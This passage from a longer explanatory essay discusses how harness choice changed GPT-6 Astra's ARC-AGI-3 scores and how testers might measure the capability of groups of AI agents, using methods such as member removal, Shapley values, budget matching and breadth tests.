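Deciding what to include is a problem for single models too. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher score as Astra's own.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface. A model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, it kept the private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a conversation with a shorter version.

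OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while cutting its output to one-sixth.

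ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. When the levels match, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 points at "high". With the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

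The Standard score measures how well Astra can play when it has to write down everything it will need later. The Provider Adapter score measures Astra together with OpenAI's way of preserving its train of thought. The second arrangement was also cheaper, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 at "max" effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that an assembled system got the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But it also points out that any developer can use the same features.

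ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard one is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Provider Adapter seems fairer in at least one respect for comparing Astra with people, because the people who set the human baseline had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

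Neither harness included instructions for playing the games, whereas some earlier results came from harnesses that contained their designers' ideas about the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The paper treats such gains as a measure of the designers' intelligence as much as the model's.

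The boundary between one system and several can also move without anyone outside the developer noticing. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers added to a model and later became part of OpenAI's model o1. Its testers gave models no tools, but they could not see whether a developer's service used its own tools before returning an answer. A product sold as one model may therefore already be several systems.

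Having the model build its own harness is one way to settle who deserves credit. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports 27 attempts at this. In each, a model wrote a harness, tried it on five games and revised it twice, without human edits. On 20 other games, the harnesses' scores ranged from zero to nearly full marks.

The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five practice games but by only 2.8 on the others, a gain that could be due to chance. Models can sometimes build very good harnesses, but in this experiment they couldn't reliably improve them. Lehmann and Vahdati argue that if an engineer has to redesign the harness for every new task, the engineer is the one who adapts. The same reasoning applies to a group of systems if its human operators choose new members and rewrite the instructions for each unfamiliar problem.

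### Signs of a group's capability

A patchwork AGI might appear without anyone announcing it, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest signs to watch for. The best groups of agents might complete harder tasks, and new combinations of agents might produce new abilities more often. They also suggest looking for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Because the change might be gradual, they would track trends as well as look for a threshold.

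Each sign can mislead. A group can complete harder tasks because one member has improved, even if the others contribute nothing. Counting new abilities requires someone to decide whether, say, translating contracts and translating leases are two abilities or one. And heavy communication isn't always productive; the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident did not improve their scores by exchanging messages.

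*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a more precise way to tell an integrated group from a collection of agents. It tests for synergy, which is information about the group's future that is available from several agents together but not from any one of them. The three random bits in *PACE* are an extreme case because they determine the answer only when combined.

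Riedl tested groups of ten agents in a guessing game. The agents could not see one another's guesses or the group's size, and learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low. Giving each agent a persona made their behaviour differ in stable ways. Telling them to think about what the others might do also made their differences complementary. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups did better only when their members were both aligned and different.

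This is good evidence of coordination, but coordination may not add any capability. If the total lies between 1 and 500, a single agent that controlled all the numbers could find it in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is hard for the group mainly because its members can't talk. A group can therefore pass Riedl's test while doing worse than a single agent.

### Removing members, matching budgets and testing breadth

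Testers could check whether each member of a group contributes by removing members one at a time. If the group's score falls when a member is removed, the group was using something that member provided. If only one member's removal changes the score, the group may be a single capable model with assistants.

The method fails when members can replace each other. Suppose a group of two translation models and a circuit model completes 90% of its tasks. Without one of the translation models it still completes 90%, so neither seems to matter, but without both it completes only 40%. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging what each member adds over every order in which members could join. If the group completes 50% of its tasks with only the translation models, each of them gets 25 points and the circuit model gets 40.

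Calculating Shapley values exactly means testing every possible subgroup. Ten agents have 1,024 subgroups, counting the empty one, and 20 agents have more than a million. Groups may also need time to adjust after losing a member, as Hutchins's sailors did when they lost their compass. A test right after the removal would exaggerate how much the group depended on that member. Removing a coordinator may also stop all work even if any other agent could have done its job.

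Matching budgets tests whether the group is better than one agent with the same resources. But in a market, testers may not be able to see how much computing power each seller uses, and the price of the work includes the seller's profit. It is also unclear whether the budget should include training. Five specialists that are cheap to run may have cost more to train than one general model. Because the choice of resource can change the result, testers should report more than one measure.

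Breadth is the hardest property to test in an open network. Suppose one set of agents passes the law tasks and a separate set passes the medicine tasks. Their combined results would show only that the network contains two narrow systems. To count as general, the network has to recognise what kind of task it has received, find the right members and handle tasks that need both law and medicine, without a person rearranging it between tests.

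Testers can fix the members, harness and budget of a company's product before they reveal the tasks. They can't do the same for a market, where agents come and go during the test. The best they can do is fix the buyer agent and its budget, let it hire whichever sellers it can find, and repeat the test over several months with new tasks.
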